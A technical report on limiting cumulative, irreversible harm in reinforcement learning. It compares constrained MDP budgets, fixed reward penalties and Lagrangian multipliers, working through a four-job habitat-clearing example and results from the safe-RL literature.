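# Budgets for irreversible harm in reinforcement learning: constraints, impact penalties and reward penalties

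## What makes a cost cumulative, and what makes it irreversible?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts on an environment, such as a habitat, a workshop or a database. Agents do damage both while they practise and while they work, and some of that damage is permanent. A machine that flattens one more patch of undergrowth than it needs to does little harm, but if it does this on every job, eventually no undergrowth is left. Researchers have tried to deal with this by giving the agent a budget, which limits the total harm it may do over a stated period, or by subtracting a penalty for harm from its reward.

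Suppose the agent drives that machine. At each step it observes the state, which includes where the machine is, which jobs remain and which plots of habitat are intact. It then takes an action, such as doing the next job fast or slowly. The environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has defined so that good work leads to high totals. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each possible action. A run is one pass from start to end. This setup is a Markov decision process if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

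The agent aims for a high total reward over the whole run, called the return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying each reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay, which gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 on the first step and as 7.29 on the fourth. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the task has no natural end.

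A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, seeing what return follows, and shifting its policy toward what worked. Because it has to try actions to learn, it will sometimes do dangerous things during training, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This rarely matters in a simulator, but they expected that nobody would be able to build a good enough simulator for some problems, and that more training would then move into the real world, where it does matter.

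They also argued that reward is the wrong place to record harm, since it mixes the harm with everything else the designer wants. They recommended keeping a separate cost and holding it under a threshold that a person picks. In what follows, a cost is a non-negative number for the harm done at one step. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, the agent receives a reward and a cost after every action, and the costs of a run add up to a total that should on average stay below a budget set by the user.

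### Adding up and coming back

A cost is cumulative when only its total matters. For example, a machine with sixty litres of fuel can burn them on one long climb or on many short errands, and either way it stops when the fuel is gone. The loss isn't permanent, because refilling the tank makes the machine as good as before.

Harm is irreversible when no later action can restore the earlier condition. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with the stock example of a vase on the shortest path across a room. If the agent walks into the vase, it breaks. Because there is only one vase, the entire loss happens in a single step and there is no running total to keep.

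When a machine clears habitat plot by plot, the cost is both cumulative and irreversible. Losing one plot may make little difference to the animals that live there, but the total number lost determines whether they survive, and the cleared plots don't come back.

Cumulative and irreversible costs are easy to confuse, partly because the arithmetic looks the same. If costs are never negative, a running total can only rise, whether it counts litres of fuel or plots of habitat. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines cost in this way, as a non-negative number summed over the run and compared with a budget B. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* allows a cost to be any real number, so a later step could reduce the total. That would be right for fuel, which can be refilled, but wrong for habitat, because the total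 would fall without any habitat being restored. A sum of costs therefore contains no information about permanence. The designer can represent permanence only by choosing what to record and whether to allow negative costs.

It is a strong assumption that only the total matters. It treats plots of land as interchangeable, which they are not if one of them holds the only nesting site. A policy can also keep the average total within a limit while still taking isolated unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* adds a second limit, on each single action, to try to prevent this.

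Whether an effect is irreversible depends partly on who is allowed to undo it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) list reversibility as one of seven properties of a side effect, separate from severity and frequency, and define an effect as reversible if the agent or anyone else can undo it. If a robot leaves marks on a wall, the effect is reversible even if the robot cannot hold a paintbrush, because a person can repaint the wall. Breaking a vase is irreversible, however skilled the robot is.

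Actions also differ in how much it costs to undo them. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that shops online. Every action costs 1, except returning an item that has already shipped, which costs 10. If the agent adds an item to the cart, it can get back to its previous state at a cost of 1, whatever happens. If it places the order and the item ships, getting back to having the item in the cart takes a return, a new search and a new attempt to add the item, which cost 12 in total if all goes well. But the item can sell out before the agent adds it, and then the agent has to search again. If every possible outcome eventually occurs, the agent does get back, but there is no finite upper bound on the cost.

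Canonaco and colleagues sort actions by how reliably they can be undone and at what cost. Some actions have a guaranteed way back, at a cost that may be bounded or unbounded, and others have a way back that may or may not work. They call an action "irreversible" only if, in every situation under consideration, at least one of its outcomes has no possible way back. (They also use the word "budget", but for the cost of recovery, whereas the budget B here limits the harm itself.) In practice there is no sharp line between actions that are very costly to undo and actions that can't be undone, and they propose that an agent get a human's approval before any action that lacks a guaranteed way back at an acceptable cost. The plots below are the simple case, because nothing can restore them.

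Irreversibility alone is not a good enough test of harm, for two reasons. First, many tasks require permanent changes. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid this, however large the reward. Ray and colleagues make the same objection to defining safety as the ability to reverse every mistake. Second, a yes-or-no test doesn't measure how much permanent damage the agent has done. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to its starting state, and breaking ninety-nine more doesn't change that, so the test gives it no reason to spare them. For harm like the clearing of habitat, a usable method has to register both that the loss is permanent and how much has been lost.

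### Four jobs and a budget of one plot

Suppose an agent has four jobs in a run and chooses whether to do each one fast or slowly. A fast job earns a reward of 10 and destroys one plot of habitat with probability 1/2, independently of the other jobs. A slow job earns 6 and destroys none. Plots never regrow. A job's cost is 1 if it destroys a plot and 0 otherwise, and the budget is B = 1, or one plot per run. There is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the four rewards.

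| Way of doing one job | Reward | Chance of destroying a plot | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Working fast every time maximizes reward. It earns 40 but destroys two plots on average, and four in an unlucky run. Always working slowly earns 24 and destroys none. The policies of interest mix fast and slow work, and each switch from slow to fast adds 4 reward and destroys another half a plot on average.

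Now suppose the designer keeps no separate cost and instead subtracts 10 from the reward whenever a plot is destroyed. If the agent works fast on all four jobs and destroys a plot only on the first, it nets 0 on that job and 30 on the other three, for a return of 30. Four slow jobs give a return of 24. Return is the agent's only measure, so the run that destroyed the plot counts as better. The reward from the later jobs offsets the penalty, but those jobs do nothing to restore the plot. A larger penalty takes more later work to offset, but any finite penalty can be offset if enough work remains.

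Discounting makes this slightly worse. With γ = 0.9, the charge of 10 counts in full on the first job and as 7.29 on the fourth, so the same damage counts for less if the agent does it later, although the plot is gone either way. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* avoids the problem by discounting rewards but not costs.

The idea that later gains make up for earlier losses comes from more than the choice of a number. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) argues that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. The paper notes that driving superbly after a crash does not compensate for it, yet the standard guarantees depend on something like that being possible. Some assume that every state is reachable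 from every other, and some assume that the agent is periodically reset to the start. Others compare the agent only with the best that anyone could do from the state it has already reached, so an agent that has caused irreparable damage counts as a success if it does as well as possible afterwards.

The four-job case includes a reset. If a run takes place in a simulator, the next run starts with all the plots restored. In a real reserve the lost plots do not come back, so an agent that keeps to a budget of one plot per run can still destroy a hundred plots in a hundred runs.

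In the simplest learning problems, where choices don't affect later situations, rewards are implicitly assumed to have a lower bound. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to acting, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower bound. Liaw and Plaut prove that, if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on the first round can have an infinite expected shortfall against the best choices. Removing the lower bound lets the reward itself express that no later reward makes up for a harm. This suits a fatal crash better than the loss of one plot among many, which is permanent but finite, and where a budget of one means that people will tolerate some loss.

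### Costs that somebody recorded and costs that nobody did

In the four-job case, somebody has already decided that plots matter, and something counts them as they are lost. Without that decision and count, the designer faces a different difficulty. Rewards and costs are ordinarily functions of what happens, and assign a number to each action in each state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, contrast that with an instruction such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which concerns what remains possible and does not require the agent to go back. They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward ranks policies just as such an instruction would, but that, except in trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment. To write the reward for a given environment, the designer would have to work out every state from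 which the agent can still return. A designer who knows the reserve that well can put a number on each permanent loss, but there is no general formula for "do nothing permanent" that works without such knowledge.

Designers usually know less than they would like about a system's side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons: side effects are hard to foresee, people use a system in a different setting from the one where its makers tested it, and people differ in what they mind. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard that no cost function included and that was discovered only after the machines had gone into use in Asia. In the reserve, the machine might keep within its limit of one plot per run but pack down the bank of a stream until the stream silts up, and the recorded cost of that damage would be zero.

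Some critics of constraints object that separate costs merely move the specification problem from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can also learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should carry over between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets. This seems right for harms that people recognise when shown them, but it helps less with the harm to the stream, because nobody thought to show people that example.

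Keeping a known cost within a limit is a different problem from making an agent respond to harm that nobody specified as a cost, and the two call for different methods. Constrained Markov decision processes address the first by maximising reward subject to limits on total cost. Impact penalties try to address the second by reducing the agent's reward according to how far it has moved its surroundings from some reference condition.

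## How does a constrained decision process express a limit on harm?

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is a Markov decision process with one or more costs and a budget for each. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. For a run of T steps and a single cost, the problem is:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ B

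E stands for the expected value, the average over everything left to chance: where the run starts, how the environment responds, and any random choices the policy makes. A designer who worries about several harms gives each one its own cost and budget, and the policy has to meet all the limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, takes the model from Eitan Altman's 1999 book and describes a limit on the expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations in the field. This limit applies only to the average, so single runs may exceed it.

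In the four-job case, a fast job destroys half a plot on average, so a budget of one plot allows two fast jobs, and the best expected return is 24 + 2 × 4 = 32.

### Choosing how often things happen

In an ordinary Markov decision process with known probabilities, working backwards from the last step finds the best policy. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) explains that this fails for a CMDP, because the best policy may have to choose at random. Working backwards also chooses the action for each state separately, but under a budget the best action in one state depends on the harm done in others. For example, whether the agent can do the fourth job fast and stay within the budget depends on how much harm it does on the other three.

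The standard solution is to choose how often each action happens and work out the policy from that. The occupancy measure of a policy, written q_h(s, a), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at step h. The expected total cost is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of q_h(s, a) times the cost of that action in that state. The expected return is the same sum with rewards in place of costs.

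Some sets of numbers don't correspond to any policy. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) gives the conditions that rule them out. The numbers can't be negative, the ones for the first step must match the probabilities of the starting states, and for every later step

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) · q_{h−1}(s′, a′),

where p(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to state s. The left side is how often the agent is in s at step h, and the right side adds up all the ways of getting there.

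The objective, the budget and these conditions are all linear in q, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software can solve efficiently. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s then gives the policy's probability of taking action a there. This method requires a finite number of states and actions. It also requires a known model of the environment, which a learning agent usually doesn't have.

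For the four jobs, the state needs to record only which job comes next, because losing a plot changes neither the pay nor the risk of later jobs. The occupancy measure is then determined by four numbers, x₁ to x₄, the probabilities of doing each job fast. The programme is to maximise 24 + 4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) while keeping (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 at or below 1. Any probabilities that add up to 2 are optimal, so the agent can do two jobs fast and two slowly, or toss a fair coin before each job to decide.

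In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári presents a proof that, in the discounted case, any policy, even one that uses the whole history, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that uses only the current state. Memory therefore doesn't help the agent if the limit is on an average.

How the agent randomises can greatly affect the risk. Suppose it tosses one coin at the start of the run, and does all four jobs fast on heads and all four slowly on tails. Each x is 1/2, just as when it tosses a new coin before every job, so the linear programme treats the two policies as the same. But the agent loses four plots in one run out of 32 with one coin, compared with one run out of 256 with four coins.

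### Why the best policy may have to toss a coin

In Szepesvári's two-state example, a run starts on the left or on the right. On the left, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which is a credit. (He writes the limit in an equivalent form, as a second reward that must average at least zero.) The budget is 0. The discount factor is also 0, so only the first step counts.

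Let β be the probability that a run starts on the left, and p the probability that the agent stays when it starts there. The expected reward is β(1 − p) + (1 − β) and the expected cost is β(1 − p) − (1 − β). The cost is within the budget only if p is at least (2β − 1)/β. Expected reward falls as p rises, so for β above 1/2 the best p is this minimum.

If three runs in four start on the left, the best p is 2/3, so the agent moves right a third of the time and earns 1/2 on average. Without randomness, it has to stay every time, because always moving breaks the limit, and it earns 1/4. If nine runs in ten start on the left, the best p rises to 8/9. The best policy here depends on how often runs start in each place, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has one policy that is best from every starting state.

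Because the limit applies to the average over all runs, runs that start on the right and stay below it allow runs that start on the left to exceed it. If all runs started on the left, nothing would offset the excess, and the agent could never move. So an agent that replans after starting on the left, with the limit applied to that start alone, will reject the plan that was best beforehand. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from any state the plan has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that limits on expected frequencies can cause this violation, and that limits on each individual run avoid it.

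Credits, or negative costs, make no sense for permanent harm. But even when costs are never negative, averaging over starting states lets harmless runs offset harmful ones. Suppose half of all runs begin on bare ground, where there is no habitat to lose. In the other half, the agent can do all four jobs fast, losing two plots on average, and still meet an average limit of one plot per run.

The best policy doesn't need much randomness. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves that with M limits, some best policy uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness would. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) gives a similar result for long-run averages, where an agent with K limits never needs to randomise in more than K states. With a single budget, the agent therefore needs to randomise between two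 actions in at most one state. If the budget in the four-job case were 3/4 of a plot, the agent could do one job fast, toss a coin for the second, and do the last two slowly.

Some designers will still not want a machine that chooses at random whether to risk damage. Szepesvári points out that random choices are hard to explain and that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for them. But ruling them out makes the problem much harder. He shows that even checking whether some non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

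### Which total stays under the limit?

So far the limit has applied to the average total, but it could apply to other quantities. Wachi and colleagues review seven common forms. The table shows what happens in the four-job case when a limit of one plot applies to different quantities, assuming the agent can see how many plots it has lost.

| What the limit of one plot applies to | Best average reward | Most plots lost in a run under a best policy |
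|---|---|---|
| Average total over all runs | 32 | 2 to 4, as several policies tie |
| Total in at least 90% of runs | 33.1 | 4 |
| Average total over the worst 10% of runs | 31.5 | 1 |
| Total of every run | 31.5 | 1 |
| Running total at every moment | 31.5 | 1 |
| Each single job | 40 | 4 |

A limit on the average gives some protection against bad runs. Because costs are never negative, an average of one plot means at most half the runs can lose two or more plots, and at most a quarter can lose all four. Policies with the same average can still differ a lot within those bounds. Doing two jobs fast and two slowly overruns the budget in 25% of runs, while flipping a single coin at the start overruns it in 34%. In experiments on choosing treatments and maintenance schedules, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*,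 report a set of strategies that all had average costs within the budget, though several had more than a fifth of their cost distribution above it.

Kim and Jang therefore limit the probability of an overrun. In this report's notation, the constraint is P(c₁ + … + c_T > B) ≤ δ, where the designer picks δ. This is harder to compute with than a limit on the average total, which is just the sum of the averages for each step. The probability of an overrun can't be added up step by step, because whether a loss on the fourth job pushes the total over the budget depends on the losses on the first three.

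A limit on the probability of an overrun also ignores how large the overrun is. With δ at 10%, the best policy in the four-job case is to work fast until a plot is lost and slowly after that, with one exception. If the agent loses a plot on the first job, 40% of the time it still does the second job fast. If it then loses a second plot, the run counts as an overrun and further losses don't raise the probability of one, so it does the last two jobs fast too. This policy earns 33.1 on average, more than the limit on the average total allows, and loses about 1.14 plots per run.

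Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on the size of an overrun. It is the average total cost over the worst share of runs, such as the worst 10%. With a share of 100% it is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks it approaches the cost of the worst possible run. Under the policy just described, the overruns are exactly the worst 10% of runs and lose three plots on average, so the CVaR is 3. A CVaR limit of 1 excludes that policy. But CVaR is still an average, so a limit of 1.5 would let the agent lose two plots in 5% of runs as long as it lost no more than one in the rest. Kim and Jang cite Chow and colleagues (2018) for limits on the CVaR of a total cost and on the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold.

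The strictest option is an almost-sure constraint, which requires the total to stay within the budget with probability one. In the four-job case, the agent works fast until it loses a plot, then slowly for the rest of the run. It earns 31.5, half a unit less than under the limit on the average total. To do this, the agent has to keep track of its losses. If it couldn't see them, it could safely do only one job fast and would earn 28. McMahan and Zhu (2023) prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policies that ignore the costs so far can be arbitrarily worse than policies that take them into account.

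McMahan and Zhu study a limit on the running total, so that c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k, with probability one. They give the example of a car with a tank of fuel, where refuelling counts as a negative cost. The car can run out of fuel before it reaches a filling station even if its net fuel use over the whole trip would be less than one tank. When costs are never negative, as with plots that never regrow, limiting the final total is equivalent to limiting every running total, because no earlier total can exceed the final one.

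McMahan and Zhu prove that seeking the same protection by setting a very low limit on the average can waste an arbitrarily large amount of reward. In the four-job case, any average limit above zero still permits a small chance of doing all four jobs fast. Only a limit of zero rules out every overrun, and it leaves the agent with a reward of 24 instead of 31.5.

Strict limits also have drawbacks. Under an almost-sure constraint, cutting the budget from 1 plot to 0.99 lowers the best reward from 31.5 to 24, because no fast job is then guaranteed to stay within the budget. The same cut to the average limit lowers the reward only from 32 to 31.92. Finding the best policy also becomes harder. McMahan and Zhu show that it is NP-hard even with a single state and two actions, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. With two or more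 budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard. However, the agent never needs to randomise under a strict limit.

A limit on each step does not stop harm from accumulating. No job destroys more than one plot, so an agent that always works fast never exceeds a limit of one plot per job.

### What discounting does to permanent harm

Many CMDPs discount costs as well as rewards. Wachi and colleagues, for instance, discount costs even in the version that limits costs in every run. Discounting is mathematically convenient, but it undercounts permanent harm.

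With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent can destroy one plot on its first step and another every 100 steps forever, and still meet a limit of 2 on the discounted total. The first plot counts as 1, the second as 0.37, the third as 0.13 and the fourth as 0.05, and the total over all steps is 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 1.58. After a million steps, the agent has destroyed 10,000 plots.

The agent can do more harm by waiting. After 390 steps, each destroyed plot adds slightly less than 0.02 to the discounted total, so the agent can destroy a hundred plots at once and still keep the total just under 2.

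Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023) say more generally, in *ACPO*, that discounted costs push algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. They limit the long-run average cost per step instead. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, cite them for the claim that a limit on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding limit on the average. Both papers state this as motivation, but a simple example confirms it. If an agent did the same expected harm at every step, a discounted limit of 2 would allow it to destroy 0.02 plots per step. If it instead did no harm for 390 steps and then destroyed one plot on every step for ever, in a reserve with no end, the discounted total would again be just under 2, but the long-run average would be one plot per step, fifty times the corresponding limit of 0.02.

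The long-run average works well for temporary costs. Yu and colleagues mention a wireless transmitter that has to keep its average delay within a bound while using as little power as possible. For permanent harm, the long-run average fails in a different way from discounting. Destroying one plot every 100 steps gives an average of 0.01, which meets a limit of 0.02 even though the total grows without bound. Any finite amount of damage also averages out to zero if the agent runs forever, so an agent that destroys all thousand plots of a reserve in its first thousand steps has a long-run average cost of zero.

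The theory behind these averages also tends to assume that nothing is permanent. Agnihotri and colleagues assume that the agent keeps coming back to every state under every policy. Yu and colleagues make the weaker assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, except states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. The reserve satisfies neither assumption if the state records which plots are intact, because an agent that works slowly can keep a plot intact forever, while an agent that destroys the plot can never get back to a state where it is intact.

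That leaves the undiscounted total, in which a lost plot counts as 1 no matter when it is lost. This is simple if the agent works for a fixed number of steps. If it works indefinitely, a finite budget requires the expected harm per step to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the sum to stay finite. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows that, under some technical conditions, linear programming still finds the best policy for undiscounted totals over infinite time.

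### A budget that starts again with every run

An undiscounted total must also cover the right period. The usual CMDP limits the cost of one run, and the count resets when the next run starts, although plots lost in a real reserve stay lost. A budget of one plot per run therefore permits the loss of a thousand plots over a thousand runs.

To limit permanent harm, the designer therefore needs to set one budget for the whole period in which the agent will act, subtract each loss from it, and carry the remainder over from one run to the next. Formally, this amounts to treating all the runs as one long run, with the plots already lost as part of the state.

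A lifetime budget can be much tighter than it looks. Suppose people are willing to lose 100 plots over 1,000 runs. That is a tenth of a plot per run, which allows one fast job every five runs. The average return per run is then 24.8, compared with 32 under a budget of one plot per run.

An average limit of 0.1 plots per run doesn't quite enforce the lifetime budget of 100 plots. If the runs are independent, total losses will usually be between 80 and 120 plots. The total is far more predictable than the loss in a single run, because good and bad luck largely cancel out, but it will still exceed 100 nearly half the time. To rule that out, the agent has to give up fast work once the budget is used up.

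McMahan and Zhu describe two papers, by Brantley and colleagues (2020) and by Cheung (2019), that limit the total over the whole of training. They contrast these with work by Chen and colleagues (2021), which gives each run its own budget and ends the run when the agent exceeds it. The agent keeps the reward it has collected by then, so exceeding the budget can be worthwhile. McMahan and Zhu add that in all three cases the trained policy need not satisfy any limit, so a lifetime budget has to keep applying after training ends. If several machines work in the same reserve, they also have to share one budget, because they are all destroying the same plots.

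## Why is a budget not the same as a penalty in the reward?

A constrained problem is harder to solve than an ordinary one, so designers often subtract a penalty for harm from the reward instead of setting a budget. With the simplest kind, a fixed penalty, the agent maximises reward minus p times cost, where p is a constant, and any standard learning algorithm can train it. Constrained decision processes would be unnecessary if, for every budget, some value of p always led to the same behaviour.

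In the four-job case, a fast job earns 10 and destroys half a plot on average, so after the penalty it is worth 10 − p/2. A slow job is worth 6, so the two are equal when p = 8.

| Penalty per plot | Best policy | Average reward before the penalty | Average plots lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8 | Every job fast | 40 | 2 |
| Exactly 8 | All policies tie | 24 to 40 | 0 to 2 |
| Above 8 | Every job slow | 24 | 0 |

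The best policy under an average limit of one lost plot earns 32, but no fixed penalty per plot makes the agent prefer it to all others. With a penalty of 7.99, the agent loses twice as many plots as the budget allows. With a penalty of 8.01, it loses none and earns 8 less than it could have within the budget. With a penalty of exactly 8, every policy scores 24 after the penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that earns 32.

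The four jobs are an extreme case because they are identical, so they all stop being worth doing fast at the same penalty. Suppose instead that working fast adds 1, 3, 5 or 7 to the reward, depending on the job. Each fast job still destroys half a plot on average, so the agent works fast only where the extra reward is more than p/2. If p is between 6 and 10, it does the two jobs with the most to gain from speed fast and the other two slowly. This loses one plot on average and earns 36, which is the best policy under the budget. With enough variety among the jobs, some fixed penalty will bring the average loss close to almost any budget.

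But the designer has to find that penalty, and find it again whenever the rewards change. If all the rewards double, a penalty of 8 leads the agent to do three jobs fast and lose 1.5 plots on average. If they halve instead, it does none fast. The best policy under the budget is the same in all three cases, because scaling every reward by the same factor doesn't change which jobs have the highest rewards or how many plots they destroy.

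### The price implied by a budget

Budgets and prices are still closely connected. The link is the Lagrangian, a standard device that combines an objective and a limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = E[r₁ + … + r_T] − λ(E[c₁ + … + c_T] − B)

Here π is the policy, and λ is the multiplier, a nonnegative penalty per unit of cost. The agent loses λ for each unit its average cost is above the budget and gains λ for each unit below it.

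We can think of L as the score in a game between two players. The first picks the policy and wants a high score, then the second picks λ and wants a low one. If the policy is over budget, the second player can make the score as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the best they can do is set λ to 0, which leaves the expected return. So the first player should pick the policy with the highest expected return among those within budget, which is the original constrained problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* presents the same argument with the signs reversed.

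Now let the second player move first. Once λ is fixed, the term λB is a constant, and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem in which each step is worth r − λc. In the four-job case, a policy that does k jobs fast on average has

L = 24 + 4k − λ(k/2 − 1) = 24 + λ + k(4 − λ/2).

For λ below 8, the best k is 4 and the score is 40 − λ. For λ above 8, the best k is 0 and the score is 24 + λ. The second player minimises the score by picking λ = 8, which gives 32. This equals the best return under the budget because the problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measure, so the order of the moves doesn't affect the final score.

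The optimal multiplier is the rate at which the best return rises as the budget grows. For a budget B between 0 and 2 plots, the best return is 24 + 8B, so the multiplier is 8. This is why cutting the average limit from 1 to 0.99 lowered the best return from 32 to 31.92. For budgets above 2 plots, the multiplier is 0, because an agent that always works fast loses only 2 plots on average and cannot use more budget.

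Each limit has its own multiplier, so with several limits the agent's reward becomes r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ and so on. Szepesvári describes the multipliers as conversion factors that merge several rewards into one. A limit that the best policy meets with room to spare has a multiplier of 0.

The multiplier is 8 here only because working fast earns 4 more and loses half a plot. Tripling every reward would raise the multiplier to 24 without changing the habitat, so it does not measure how bad it is to lose a plot. People decide how much habitat loss to accept when they set the budget, and the multiplier follows from the budget and the rewards.

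### Why the right price is not enough

Even a designer who knew the optimal multiplier could not simply replace the budget with a fixed penalty. Szepesvári calls the argument for doing so "seriously flawed". With the multiplier fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision problem, which always has a best policy without randomness, whereas the best policy under a budget may have to randomise. The constrained optimum is among the best policies with that penalty, but it ties with others that may be far over or under budget.

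His two-state example shows that the optimal multiplier doesn't determine how often the agent should move right. When the agent starts on the left, moving right adds 1 to both the reward and the cost, so with a multiplier of 1, moving and staying are equally good. The optimal multiplier is 1 whether three runs in four or nine in ten start on the left, but the agent should move right a third of the time in the first case and a ninth of the time in the second.

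Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, even if she always plays rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. To leave him nothing to exploit, Alice must also play each move a third of the time.

The multiplier has the same role as Bob in the four-job case. At a multiplier of 8, all policies score 32 on the Lagrangian. If the agent always works fast, raising the multiplier lowers the score. If it always works slowly, cutting the multiplier to 0 lowers the score to 24. Policies that lose exactly one plot on average score 32 at every multiplier. The solution is therefore a multiplier paired with a policy that is best at that multiplier and uses exactly the budget. Training algorithms search for this pair by raising the multiplier when the agent loses more plots on average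 than the budget allows and lowering it when the agent loses fewer. If the multiplier hovers around 8, the agent can swing between always working fast and always working slowly.

### What a single reward can rank

So far the penalty has been the same for every plot. A designer could instead penalize some jobs more than others, or use a reward that doesn't depend on plots. Skalse and Abate ask which tasks a reward can express if it assigns one number to each action in each state. They count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order. They require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to distinguish better from worse among the flawed policies that training does find.

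They prove that if a single reward reproduces a ranking that depends on several objectives, then a weighted sum of those objectives with constant weights reproduces it too. Here, that sum is reward minus a constant multiple of cost. They formalise maximising reward subject to a threshold on cost as a ranking that places every policy that meets the threshold above every policy that misses it, ordering the first group by reward and the second by how badly they miss. Except in degenerate cases, no weighted sum reproduces this ranking, so no single reward does either. The degenerate cases are that no policy meets the threshold, that every policy does, or that the two objectives rank all policies the same way.

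Their proof is general, but a short argument is enough for the four jobs. Tossing a single coin at the start to decide whether to do all four jobs fast or all four slowly is one of the best policies under the limit, so it ranks above both always working fast and always working slowly. Under any single reward, its score is the average of those two policies' scores. An average can't be higher than both scores, so no single reward gives the right ranking.

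The result depends on requiring the reward to rank policies. Skalse and Abate point out that a reward can always make one chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for every action the policy would take and −1 for every other action. For instance, this can make it optimal to do the first two jobs fast and the last two slowly, which is one of the best policies under the budget.

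This is not much use in practice, because the designer has to solve the constrained problem before writing the reward, and the reward ranks the other policies badly. Always working fast and always working slowly each depart from the plan on two jobs and score −2, although the first is far over budget and the second destroys nothing. Doing the first two jobs slowly and the last two fast is as good as the plan but scores −4, the worst possible. An agent that learned imperfectly from this reward could end up with any policy, including one far over budget.

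The trick also fails for policies that have to randomise. If two actions are equally good in some state, any mixture of them is just as good, so no reward makes one particular mixture the only best choice. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. The same applies to moving right a third of the time in the two-state example.

One might object that a budget doesn't rank all policies, and that Skalse and Abate chose only one of the possible rankings. They report a result by Miura (2022) that avoids this objection by defining a task as a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones. A CMDP expresses the task if its limits allow every acceptable policy and exclude every unacceptable one. A reward expresses it if the acceptable policies are optimal and the unacceptable ones are not. Miura found that CMDPs can express strictly more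 tasks of this kind than rewards can.

### When large losses should count for more

A designer may also want large losses to count more than proportionally. Losing four plots in one run might be much worse than losing one plot in each of four runs. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward can build in this aversion by applying a nonlinear increasing function to the return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, and two rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So a designer can't turn a reward into a new one whose return is, say, the logarithm of the old return.

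The theorem covers all sequences of states and actions, including ones that could never happen in a given environment. If each state records how the agent got there, a reward can treat the same action differently depending on what came before, and the restriction no longer applies. Skalse and Abate find this workaround unsatisfying because it takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the resulting reward won't carry over to another one. For budgets, though, the state needs only one extra number, the remaining budget.

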